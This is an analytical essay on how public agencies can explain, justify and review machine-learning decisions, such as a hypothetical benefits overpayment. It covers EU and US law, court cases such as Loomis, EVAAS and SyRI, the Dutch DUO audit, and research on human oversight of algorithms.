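People can also judge a description of a group directly. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek, 2024) presents a program that describes groups made by any clustering method. It searches for short rules that cover most of a group and few cases outside it. In one example, a rule about age and education covers 92% of a group of people, and 4% of the people who fit the rule belong to other groups.

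Twelve computer science students and graduates rated such descriptions from 1 to 7, in 36 evaluations across 12 clustering results. They did not know which method had produced each description.

| Description | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Cluster-Explorer's rules | 5.92 |
| Rules from a random forest | 3.71 |
| Rules from a single decision tree | 3.42 |
| The case nearest the centre of the group | 1.7 |

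The gap between the first and last rows is wide enough that rules would probably beat central cases again with similar participants. The study supports little beyond that, because each clustering result had only three evaluations and the participants already knew about data analysis, unlike many caseworkers. Ofek also told them how much of the group each rule covered and how often the rule was wrong, but gave no such figures for the central cases. Cluster-Explorer is designed to optimize both of these qualities, among others.

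The main limitation of the ratings is that they measure preference, not understanding. To test understanding, a researcher could give people a description of the groups and ask them to place new cases in the right ones. For k-means, the centres determine exactly where a new case belongs, while a rule that covers 92% of a group misses the other 8%. Ratings can't show whether people who dislike the centres would still sort some borderline claims better with them or would give up on the arithmetic.

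### Alarms and the missing comparison

The experiments closest to an analyst's daily work with alarms concern a model trained on labels. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) asked fraud analysts to review real transactions, first with only the data, then with the model's score added, and then with an explanation as well. The analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. They were more accurate with an explanation than with the score and no explanation, but still less accurate than with only the data. Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the real job and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

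These results may not apply to an anomaly detector. An analyst who receives "unusual, 0.58" also has to decide whether that kind of oddity has anything to do with fraud. An explanation might help her more because she starts with less information, or it might persuade her that a legitimate claim is suspicious.

None of the experiments described here gave similar people the same task with explanations from both kinds of learning. Haag's 0.09 and the 90% in the intrusion test can't be compared, since one measures better decisions and the other recognition of a theme. The benefits office could make a fair comparison with a random forest trained on inspectors' verdicts and an isolation forest trained without them. Both consist of many decision trees, so the form of the model would be similar. The office would then:

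1. Choose claims whose true status inspectors have established independently.
2. Select them so that both systems are right equally often, since a more accurate system would otherwise make its explanations look better.
3. Assign each caseworker at random to one of the systems, with or without explanations.
4. Record how often caseworkers accept correct flags, reject wrong ones and reach the right decision.

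The main result is how much more explanations raise accuracy with one model than with the other. If they raise it from 70% to 74% with the random forest and from 68% to 70% with the isolation forest, the gains are 4 and 2 points, so labels are associated with an extra gain of 2 points.

Part of that difference could come from the wording on the screen, because "overpaid, 62%" and "unusual, 0.58" can prompt different reactions. The office could test this by adding groups of caseworkers who see "check this claim" instead of either system's label and score, with the explanation still underneath.

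Such an experiment would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.09 standard deviations at the usual significance level, researchers need about 3,900 people in two equal groups. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 between two gains, they need about 15,500 people in four equal groups. They would need fewer if each caseworker used both systems, but what caseworkers learned from one system might affect how they used the other. A smaller experiment would also be enough if labels make explanations much more useful.

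## Justifying the use of a system and giving reasons to the person affected

The benefits office can explain claim D's 62% exactly: time on benefit and savings each added 0.5 to the log-odds. That explains the number but doesn't justify taking money from the claimant. The office also needs a good reason to use such a system, and a good reason for what it does to this person.

### What a label lets an agency approve

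Whether it is fair to use a system at all for a given purpose is what Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (2023), call the question of legitimacy. They put it before questions about how a system treats different groups, because making a fundamentally unjust system more even-handed may only help to keep it in place. They distinguish three forms of automation:

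- Programmers translate written rules into software, such as a test of whether savings exceed the legal limit.
- A model learns to copy decisions that people made in the past, such as teachers' grades for essays.
- A model learns to predict an outcome that an organization cares about, and the organization acts on the predictions.

The last of these, which they call predictive optimization, changes what people argue about. A committee that writes benefit rules argues about which facts should count and how much. If an algorithm sets the weights, people argue mostly about the target, which is whatever the label records. Barocas and colleagues see some advantage in this, because rule-makers often leave their aims unstated. They cite research by Johnson and Zhang on US housing authorities, which rarely explained why they put veterans ahead of households especially burdened by rent, although helping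 those households seems closer to the basic purpose of housing assistance. An agency that trains a model on labels has to name its target, so a legislature can approve or reject it.

Clustering fits none of the three forms. K-means puts claims C and D in group 2 because both claimants have spent 20 months on benefit, but nothing happens to the claimants until somebody decides what the group is for. The office could offer the group's members job training, pass their files to a specialist team or send inspectors to their homes. The calculation would be the same in each case, so it can't justify any of these choices.

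A label can measure the wrong thing, which weakens this apparent case for labels. Police forces often predict arrests rather than crimes because nobody can observe every crime. Barocas and colleagues add that even perfect records of crime might not help, since accurate predictions may lead the police to observe more crimes without preventing any. They also question the usual account of the health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which is that the developers mistook costs for medical need. The health system may simply have wanted to reduce its costs. If so, the label matched the goal, and any objection should be to the goal.

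A clear explanation can even make a bad target more persuasive. Suppose caseworkers have always searched the files of self-employed claimants more thoroughly, and have therefore found more overpayments there. A scorecard trained on their findings adds a point for self-employment. Anyone can follow the scorecard, but the extra point partly reflects how thoroughly the caseworkers searched. The label "overpaid, 62%" also seems to be a reason for an inspection, so an office can easily use it without justifying its choice further. If the office inspected everyone in group 2 instead, it would have to say why it is interested in people with long claims.

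### Individual judgement, rational rules and review

Bell measures artificial intelligence against three principles of American administrative law. Under these principles, agencies should judge people individually by announced criteria, their rules should be a rational way to achieve their goals, and outsiders should be able to review their decisions.

A model can show that claims with certain features often involve overpayments, but not that a particular claim does. However, Barocas and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, point out that no prediction is fully individual. A car insurer that puts a tracking device in a customer's car still has to compare her driving with other people's. In their view, the real complaint is usually that the decision-maker left out something relevant, such as that the savings belong to the claimant's mother. Software may have no field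 for such a fact, even if the claimant is willing to supply it. In one assessment for state-funded care, the assessor recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

Bell accepts that ordinary rules misjudge people too. In 1960 the US Federal Aviation Administration barred airline pilots from flying once they reached 60, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. Many older pilots had a much lower risk than many younger ones, and a rule that considered several health factors would have grounded fewer pilots unnecessarily. An algorithm can consider far more factors than a written rule, so it may make fewer such mistakes.

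A learned model is harder to reconcile with announced criteria. In *Allentown Mack v. NLRB*, the US Supreme Court held that an agency may not announce one standard and apply another. Bell argues that a learned model does much the same, because it creates a new standard and applies it consistently but out of sight. Suppose benefits law limits savings to 2,500 euros but doesn't limit how long someone can receive benefits. The office's logistic regression still adds 0.1 to the log-odds for every month on benefit, so an office that refused claims on the score alone would penalize people for something the law permits. This is easy to see in the formula but could be hard to see in a deep network trained on the same labels.

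For the second principle, Bell imagines an algorithm that finds a link between truck drivers' accidents and their credit scores, genetic markers and family history of alcohol abuse. He expects courts to strike down a licensing rule based on these facts unless the agency can show an intuitive or causal connection to dangerous driving. Such a rule would also encourage drivers to improve their credit scores instead of their driving.

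Bell's distinction between predictions and past facts matters most for claim D. An agency that licenses pilots has to predict how they will perform, and machine learning is good at prediction. But whether the office overpaid claim D is a question about the past, which the bank statements may answer. The 62% is a reason to look at the statements first, but it can't replace them.

### Reasons for this decision

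In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), Sarid and Ben-Zvi make a moral argument for giving reasons to the person affected. They argue that an agency that withholds its reasons treats her as an object rather than as someone who can understand and judge what the state does to her. They also worry that heavy use of systems nobody understands would, in the long run, make government itself harder for citizens to understand.

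They apply these arguments only to what they call inscrutable algorithms, whose predictions people can't independently verify at the time they receive them. They exclude facial recognition, for instance, because an official can compare the photographs herself. By this definition, a deep network trained on labels to predict reoffending is inscrutable and k-means run on two columns of data is not, so whether an algorithm is inscrutable doesn't depend on whether it uses labels.

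Coglianese and Lehr take a more permissive view in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019). They conclude that American agencies can lawfully use such algorithms, because an agency can meet the legal demand for reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic operation and showing that it performs as intended. On this view, the office would not have to reconstruct every step that led to claim D's score.

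Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer a similar argument by other scholars with the example of an official who refuses a claim for benefits. When the claimant asks why, the official explains who appointed her, under which laws, and how she guards against bias. All of this may be true and useful, but the claimant still doesn't know why the official refused the claim. They think an agency that discloses only an algorithm's design also fails to explain its decision.

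Some defenders of opaque algorithms reply that nobody can trace the processes in an official's brain either. Sarid and Ben-Zvi respond that the law requires a justification for a decision, not an account of what caused it. A caseworker can justify a decision by pointing to the savings limit, without knowing how their brain reached it. Barocas and colleagues add that bureaucracies usually make high-stakes decisions, and that they have procedures for giving reasons and correcting mistakes because individual judgement is unreliable.

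The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Coglianese and Lehr describe what American law requires, while Sarid and Ben-Zvi describe a moral drawback and accept that accuracy or speed can sometimes outweigh it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also note that English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although courts require them when they are needed to scrutinize a decision. But an office that follows only Coglianese and Lehr's advice could satisfy a court and still leave a claimant unable to say what the office got wrong.

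Labels make it easier to disclose what Coglianese and Lehr recommend, because the office can name the target as its purpose and report the result of a held-out test. Labels help much less with giving the individual reasons that Sarid and Ben-Zvi want.

### What follows from the output

Bell describes two American agencies that used machine learning systems without leaving the final decision to them. His account dates from 2021, and agencies often replace such tools, so the examples show possible uses and may not describe current practice.

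The Social Security Administration tried to group similar disability claims so that it could assign each group to a single judge. It also estimated each claim's chance of success and moved the claims likely to succeed to the front of the queue, but a judge still decided every claim.

The Securities and Exchange Commission used a system called ARTEMIS to look for people who repeatedly trade on inside information. Software searched company announcements, and a learning algorithm picked out events that might deserve investigation. If an official agreed, the staff asked brokers for trading records. An unsupervised model then compared the new records with earlier ones to look for anomalies.

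| Use | How the system learned | What follows from the output |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping disability claims | Without labels | The same judge may hear similar claims |
| Ordering the queue | To predict awards | Some claimants wait longer than others |
| Finding unusual trades | Without labels | Officials may investigate a trader |
| Refusing credit or a benefit on a score | Usually from labels | The person loses money or an opportunity |

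The demand for individual reasons grows with what the person stands to lose, whether the system's learning was supervised or unsupervised. A claimant has little cause to complain that software grouped her file with similar ones if every judge applies the same standards. The order in which claims are heard matters more, because someone with a strong but unusual claim could wait months longer for money she needs.

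Anomaly detectors are easiest to defend when investigators use an alarm only to decide where to look. Bell notes that American law gives agencies wide discretion over whom to investigate, and generally doesn't count an unsuccessful investigation as a harm. This argument suits traders better than benefit claimants, who lose money before anyone has found anything wrong if the office stops their payments while it investigates. The problem also arises outside the imaginary office. Sarid and Ben-Zvi report that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used an inscrutable algorithm to choose which claims for universal credit, the country's main working-age benefit, to investigate.

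Who pays for mistakes also matters. Barocas and colleagues consider credit card fraud detection a low-stakes use, partly because American law caps a customer's liability at $50 under certain conditions. They see less need for a formal way to contest the model because the bank bears most of the cost of errors.

Investigators have a reason to keep some details secret. If claimants know that the office checks everyone with more than 2,000 euros in savings, some may move money before they apply. Bell adds that people may treat published enforcement criteria, rather than the law, as the real rule. The office can keep its selection criteria partly confidential, but this does not justify withholding the evidence for a decision it has already made.

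### What the law requires now

The main duties depend on the kind of decision and how much a person was involved in it:

| Law | When the duty applies | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing has legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An organization uses the output of a listed high-risk system in a decision that seriously affects someone | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
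| UK data protection law | A significant decision involves no meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to object and human intervention |
| US credit law | A lender refuses credit | The specific principal reasons |

Article 22 of the GDPR generally bars solely automated decisions of this kind, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorization and explicit consent. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), clarified what people can learn about such decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because her credit standing was too poor according to an automated assessment. The credit agency told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally. The information she received also suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

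The CJEU held that the customer had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It linked this to her right to contest the decision, since a person can hardly challenge a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Because of the word "actually", a company that adds an explanation after training risks breaching this requirement if it describes a simple approximation instead of the model it used and the two differ in the customer's case.

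The court also ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The office therefore couldn't meet the duty by sending the claimant its logistic regression, even though the model is interpretable. In a press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If a company says the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

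These rights may not apply if the system only flags claim D and a caseworker makes the decision. But the office can't avoid them by having a caseworker merely approve whatever the system recommends. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the court had already ruled in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A benefits office whose caseworkers nearly always follow the score could face a similar argument.

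Article 86 of the AI Act reaches further in one respect, because it can apply even if a person makes the final decision. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the sections that classify and regulate the listed high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 isn't among the exceptions listed in Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the amendments leave the dates of duties they don't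 address unchanged.

Article 86 therefore appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them don't yet apply, so an organization could argue that the right to an explanation has no practical effect until December 2027. An office would be unwise to rely on that argument, since it will have to give explanations soon anyway.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allowed solely automated decisions in more circumstances, subject to safeguards. As a result, the regulator, the ICO, put its guidance on explaining AI decisions under review, so organizations should treat the existing version with caution. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, either at once or on request. A lender can't simply say that the applicant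 failed to reach a qualifying score. These rules don't cover benefits, but they set a useful standard for any notice of a decision based on a score.

None of these duties depends on whether a system learned from labels. The GDPR defines profiling as "any form of automated processing" that evaluates personal aspects of someone, which can include assigning them to a cluster. The AI Act covers systems that learn with or without labels, though it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. But labels can make compliance easier. If a lender refuses an applicant because a system trained without labels found her finances unusual, it may be able to list the unusual features, but it will struggle to explain why they make her less likely to repay.

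### Two notices for claim D

Suppose the office wants to recover 600 euros from the claimant. It could send this notice:

> Our system assessed your claim with the formula log-odds = −3 + 0.1 × months + 0.5 × savings. Your result was 62%, which is above our threshold. We have probably overpaid you, so we will deduct 600 euros from your next payments.

The formula and the result are correct, but the notice is inadequate. The claimant can't tell what she did wrong or what evidence would help her. The office also presents an estimate as a finding. A better notice would begin with the decision and the evidence:

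> We overpaid you 600 euros between March and May. The law allows savings of up to 2,500 euros, and your bank statements for those months show 3,000 euros. A caseworker checked the statements and made this decision. A computer program selected your claim for checking. It compared your time on benefit (20 months) and your savings with past claims, and estimated a 62% chance that a caseworker would find an overpayment. We check every claim above 50%. The program would not have selected your claim if you had 2,000 euros or less in savings, or had spent 15 months or less on benefit. We did not use its estimate as evidence that we overpaid you. If the savings are not yours or the amount is wrong, please send us proof within 30 days. You can see your file, ask a different caseworker to review the decision, or appeal. We will not deduct anything while we review it.

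The first paragraph gives the claimant a fact and a rule that she can dispute. The second separates the reason for checking her claim from the reason for the decision. If the office had good reason to keep its selection thresholds secret, it could leave them out without weakening the case for recovering the money.

If an anomaly detector had selected the claim, only the second paragraph would need to change. The office could write that the program selected the claim because 20 months on benefit is unusual among the claims on file, and that unusual claims are often correct. The bank statements would still justify the decision.

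An office that deducted the money based only on a system's output could not tell the claimant what was wrong with her claim. It could say only that caseworkers had found overpayments in many similar claims, which is a fact about other people, if it used the supervised model, or that few claims looked like hers, if it used the anomaly detector.

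## Reviewing an output that has been challenged

The claimant writes back to the office that 2,000 of the 3,000 euros in her account belong to her mother, and asks for a different caseworker to review the decision. This caseworker has to find out whether the office overpaid her and whether the program handled claim D as the office described. The first answer determines who keeps the 600 euros, but a fault in the program could affect thousands of other claims.

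### The steps of a review

The reviewer can proceed in this order:

1. Recover the model, the inputs and the threshold exactly as they were on the day of the decision.
2. Run the model again and compare the result with the recorded output.
3. Change the disputed facts and see whether the output changes.
4. Look for evidence that does not come from the system.
5. Decide the case afresh and write down the reasons.

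For claim D, the saved formula and inputs should give 62% again. If they give 58%, the office has kept the wrong model or the wrong inputs, and the reviewer has to find out which. She then recalculates with savings of 1,000 euros instead of 3,000. The log-odds fall to −3 + 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, or 38%, so the program would not have selected the claim.

Neither that result nor the 62% shows whether the claimant is right. The reviewer still needs bank records that show who paid in the 2,000 euros, and needs to know how benefits law treats money that a claimant holds for someone else. If the money is the mother's and the law disregards it, the claimant is within the 2,500-euro limit and owes nothing.

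Each kind of output needs different records:

| Step | Supervised prediction | Cluster | Anomaly alert | Language model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | Parameters, inputs, threshold, meaning of the label | Centres, features, units, number of groups, all cases in the file | Definition of the score, alarm limit, cases used for comparison | Model version, full prompt, attached documents, sampling settings |
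| Reproduce | Run the saved model once | Assign the case to the saved centres, then rerun the clustering | Recalculate the score against the old file | Ask many times and count the different answers |
| Vary disputed facts | Enter the corrected facts | Correct the facts and see who changes group | Correct the entry and compare the score with the limit | Correct or remove the disputed passage |
| Seek independent evidence | Evidence about what the label records | Evidence about the purpose for which the office uses the group | Evidence of an error or fraud | The documents behind each statement |
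| Decide afresh | Did the office overpay her? | Does the group justify what the office did? | Is anything wrong besides rarity? | Does the file support the answer? |

The language model is the hardest of the four to reproduce. It usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so the same file can produce "probably overpaid" on Monday and "no clear sign of overpayment" on Tuesday. Turning off the random choice may not make the answers identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which a model received the same request 1,000 times with random choice turned off and gave 80 different answers. The paper traces the differences to the way servers group requests, which slightly changes the rounding of the calculations. A supplier may also withdraw the version the office used. An office that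 can't save the model should at least save the prompt, the documents and the answer.

### Why a cluster has to be rerun

A reviewer can reproduce a supervised prediction with only the saved model and the claimant's data. With a saved k-means model, she can also quickly check which centre is nearest to a claim. But this doesn't tell her whether the claimant meaningfully belongs with the others in that cluster, because the centres depend on the office's choices and on everyone else in the file.

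Suppose four claimants have the same savings and have spent 10, 16, 20 and 30 months on benefit. The best split into two groups is {10, 16, 20} and {30}, with a total squared distance of about 51, compared with 68 for {10, 16} and {20, 30}. The last claimant then proves that she has spent 24 months on benefit, not 30. The best split is now {10, 16} and {20, 24}, with a total squared distance of 26. The claimant with 20 months has moved to the long-term group, although nothing in that claimant's file has changed.

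The reviewer should therefore rerun the clustering with other reasonable settings and record who shares the claimant's group each time. In the original four claims, k-means put D with C, but a change of units or starting points put her with B instead. With three groups and savings in thousands, two results are equally good, and D shares a group with C in one and is alone in the other. An office shouldn't send inspectors to D's home on the basis of a grouping that changes this easily.

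If D stays in the same group under every reasonable setting, the grouping is stable, but the reviewer still has to ask what the grouping justifies. Retraining can also change a supervised model's predictions, especially a neural network's, but the office can then use held-out labels to help choose between the versions.

### What three courts could check

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included a COMPAS risk assessment, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The report warned that such scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation.

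Justice Bradley wrote the state supreme court's opinion on the appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis could check his own answers and criminal record, which COMPAS used as inputs, but could not see how the program weighted them. A defence expert testified that the sentencing court did not know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

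The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to let them determine the sentence. It also required warnings on the scores, as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported. One warning to judges is that the supplier keeps its method secret. Justice Abrahamson (2016), concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, added that a judge who considers such a score must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

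The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. Nobody can test that statement, since he had already seen the scores when he passed sentence. A reviewer who writes down a provisional view before looking at the score leaves better evidence of whether it influenced her.

The Houston school district used a system called EVAAS to rate teachers by their students' test results. According to the federal court's opinion in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the supplier, SAS, compared the average growth in a teacher's students' scores with the state average, then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. A teacher with a result of −3.0 and a standard error of 1.4 would have an index of −2.14. If a correction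 changed the result to −2.7, the index would be −1.93 and the teacher would move up a category.

Teachers had little chance of obtaining such a correction. SAS kept its code secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. The district conceded that teachers could not replicate their scores from the information they had. The teachers' expert could not replicate them either, although he had far more access to the code. The district had told teachers that recalculating one person's score would require it to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility" in a passage that Ravitch (2017) reproduces in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*.

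The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas distinguished two meanings of accuracy that a reviewer also needs to keep apart. A score can be calculated correctly from the supplier's formula and the right data and still fail to measure good teaching. The teachers could not check even the calculation, so the court let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial, though it rejected their other constitutional claims. The case settled before trial, so the court never decided whether any teacher's score was wrong. *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (American School & University, 2017) reports that in the October 2017 settlement, the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 in legal fees.

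The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for possible benefit and tax fraud. It linked records from different public bodies, compared them with a risk model, and reported people who seemed worth investigating. Civil society groups challenged the law behind it, and the District Court of The Hague ruled on the challenge in *NJCM and others v. the Netherlands* (2020).

The government disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree, but gave the judges no way to verify this. People also received no automatic notice that SyRI had processed their data or reported them as a risk. The court held that the law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because it was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion into private life, a conclusion that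 did not depend on finding an error in any report.

### Whether the systems learned

People often cite these cases as examples of opaque machine learning, but the records support a narrower description:

| System | What it compared | Did it learn from data? | What stopped outsiders from checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | A defendant's answers and record with those of other offenders | At least one scale, by fitting weights | The supplier kept the weights secret |
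| EVAAS | Students' test results with expected results | Yes, by fitting a statistical model | Secret code, and scores that depended on one another |
| SyRI | Linked government records with risk indicators | Unknown | The government kept the model secret |

The supplier's 2015 guide for practitioners describes the COMPAS score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of a few items, such as age and history of violence. Each weight depends on how strongly the item was related to reoffending in past data, so the weights come from labelled examples, as they do in the office's logistic regression. This suggests a need to qualify Rudin's description of COMPAS as a system that experts designed without machine learning, although statisticians used this method long before anyone called it machine learning. The guide does not print the weights, so an outsider knows the form of the model but can't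 calculate a score.

EVAAS is harder to classify. *Seven Houston Teachers, Houston Federation of Teachers File Lawsuit*, a report in African-American News & Issues, describes a model that used earlier test scores to predict a student's growth. The later test results are known, so the model can learn from them and people can check its predictions. But no record contains a teacher's true effect on her students. EVAAS estimated that effect from the difference between actual and expected results, so checking the predicted scores could not show that the ratings were right.

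In the SyRI case, the Dutch court noted that the law allowed the use of deep learning and data mining, but the court could not establish whether the government had used either.

Secrecy was the main obstacle in all three cases. A court can remove it by ordering disclosure, if necessary only to an expert who must keep the details confidential. If the supplier of COMPAS disclosed a short list of weights, Loomis's lawyer could work out the score by hand. An expert given a language model's billions of parameters could rerun the model, but nobody could follow the calculation. The failed replication in Houston shows that partial access to code isn't enough even for a conventional statistical model, because an expert also needs the data and a complete record of how the supplier processed it.

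### Guidance for American judges

The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, published in 2025, gives American judges newer guidance on such evidence. Its chapter on AI, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, is by Baker and Hobart (2025), who also co-wrote the earlier guide for federal judges. They advise that the labels in supervised learning should ideally be true outcomes rather than past decisions. A lender, for example, should train its model on whether borrowers repaid, not on whether a loan officer approved them.

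Baker and Hobart write that unsupervised learning is "harder to check or validate" because it has no labelled answers to compare with the outputs. This claim is about checking, which makes it sounder than the common claim that unsupervised systems can hardly be explained. They attribute the "black box" to neural networks, which they say can be used in supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Their example is a hypothetical deep network that predicts reoffending, a task for which developers normally use labels. Judges and lawyers might not know whether the network gave weight to race, or even to the letter "S" in a defendant's name.

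Baker and Hobart's chapter says that more detailed and layered algorithms are generally more accurate but harder to explain. The claim about accuracy needs more caution, because the comparisons on tabular data found only small differences in most cases. A judge should therefore ask how accurate a simple model is on the same task before accepting that the complex one was necessary.

Many of Baker and Hobart's questions for judges match those in the earlier guide. An especially useful question in a review is whether the system works as well in the field as in testing. They also warn that, unlike a standard DNA test, the same tool may be more or less reliable at different times, because some systems keep learning and the data they receive can change. The supplier's original test results therefore may not show how reliable the tool was when it produced the challenged output. Many systems do not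 learn after training, so a judge should also ask whether the developers had updated the model by then.

The chapter is guidance, and efforts to add a binding rule have stalled. In May 2025, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 (reprinted by the product liability blogger Bexis, 2025). Under the proposal, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if that rule would apply to the same evidence presented by an expert. Rule 702 requires sufficient facts or data, reliable methods, and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The proposal does not distinguish between systems trained with and without labels.

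The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (*Meeting Agenda*, 2026). Many objections concerned the proposed rule's scope or necessity. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained that "machine-generated evidence", read literally, could include a computer printout. The Department of Justice argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence, as Williams (2026) reports in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Bar Association also called the proposal redundant.

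In June 2026, the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for revision and further study, according to the law firm Proskauer's copy of the same article. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in late August that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn. For now, judges must apply the existing rules of evidence.

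### An audit of a whole system

Individual reviews can miss a fault that affects a whole group. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to help choose which students to investigate. The agency was looking for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home but lived with their parents. A student could clear her name by proving that she lived at her stated address, and still not learn that the score selected students like her far more often than others.

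DUO's system did not learn. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, reproduce its whole formula:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + an adjustment).

The adjustment depends on the student's recorded ages and how long she has lived away from home, and for many students it is zero. A 19-year-old who lives 7 kilometres from her parents gets 65 points. If she is in the lowest level of vocational education, this is multiplied by 1.2, which gives 78, or "high risk". If she is at a university, it is multiplied by 0.8, which gives 52, or "medium risk". Anybody could have followed this calculation, yet the discrimination it contributed to went unnoticed for more than ten years. In 2024 the government apologized to students with a non-European migration background and announced 61 million euros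 in compensation. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) quotes a former student who felt that nobody had looked at the problem seriously.

An earlier audit had compared the scores with national statistics on migration background. Holstege and colleagues asked whether an auditor without such statistics could have found the problem by clustering. Their tool starts with all students in one group and repeatedly does the following:

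1. Choose the group in which the risk classifications vary most.
2. Split it in two with k-modes, a version of k-means for categories. The centre is the most common value of each feature, and the distance is the number of features that differ.
3. Keep the split if both parts are large enough and at least one has a share of high-risk students no lower than before.

The researchers formed the groups from 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%. This matters because an algorithm that searches for groups with different rates will find some by chance, and a test on the same data would mistake them for bias. For 2014, after they left out students whose distance from their parents was unknown, the results for 214,599 students were:

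| Group | Share of students | Classified as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all at university | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| 2, more often in higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| 3, more often in vocational education and near their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |

For 2019, the tool found two groups of students. In the first, 17% were classified as high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background. In the second, 46% were classified as high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background.

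In both years, the group with the highest share of high-risk students also had the highest estimated share of students with a non-European background. The tool alone could not have shown this, because it clustered students by education, age and distance, the same features that determine most of the score. Finding that students in vocational education who live near their parents often get high scores mostly restates DUO's formula. The link to migration background came from national statistics that the researchers added afterwards. Without those statistics, an auditor would have had only a description of group 3 and a reason to investigate who was in it.

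The measure of bias is also limited because it compares how often students were classified as high risk, not how often they were classified wrongly. DUO had established the correct classification for only 3,179 students, all of whom it had chosen to investigate. Statistical significance adds little, because with so many students even small differences are significant. The difference between Group 2 and the other students was highly significant, although it was only two percentage points. Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool can't establish unlawful discrimination and recommend it as a starting point for human experts.

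### Whether human reviewers correct algorithms

All of these safeguards depend on people who are willing and able to overrule a system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on such people. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, others insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful oversight, for instance that officials understand the system and can override it. Green argues that the evidence gives little reason to expect people to oversee algorithms well. They often defer to wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

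He also thinks the policies can do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the official who approves its outputs, and then blame that official when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that evidence before the agency adopted the system.

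Evidence from a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) covers a period when a technical fault gave staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they could not see the correct one. Unlike many participants in laboratory experiments, they had other information about the families. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation. Staff decisions reduced the gap to 9 points, though this doesn't show that the individual decisions were more accurate.

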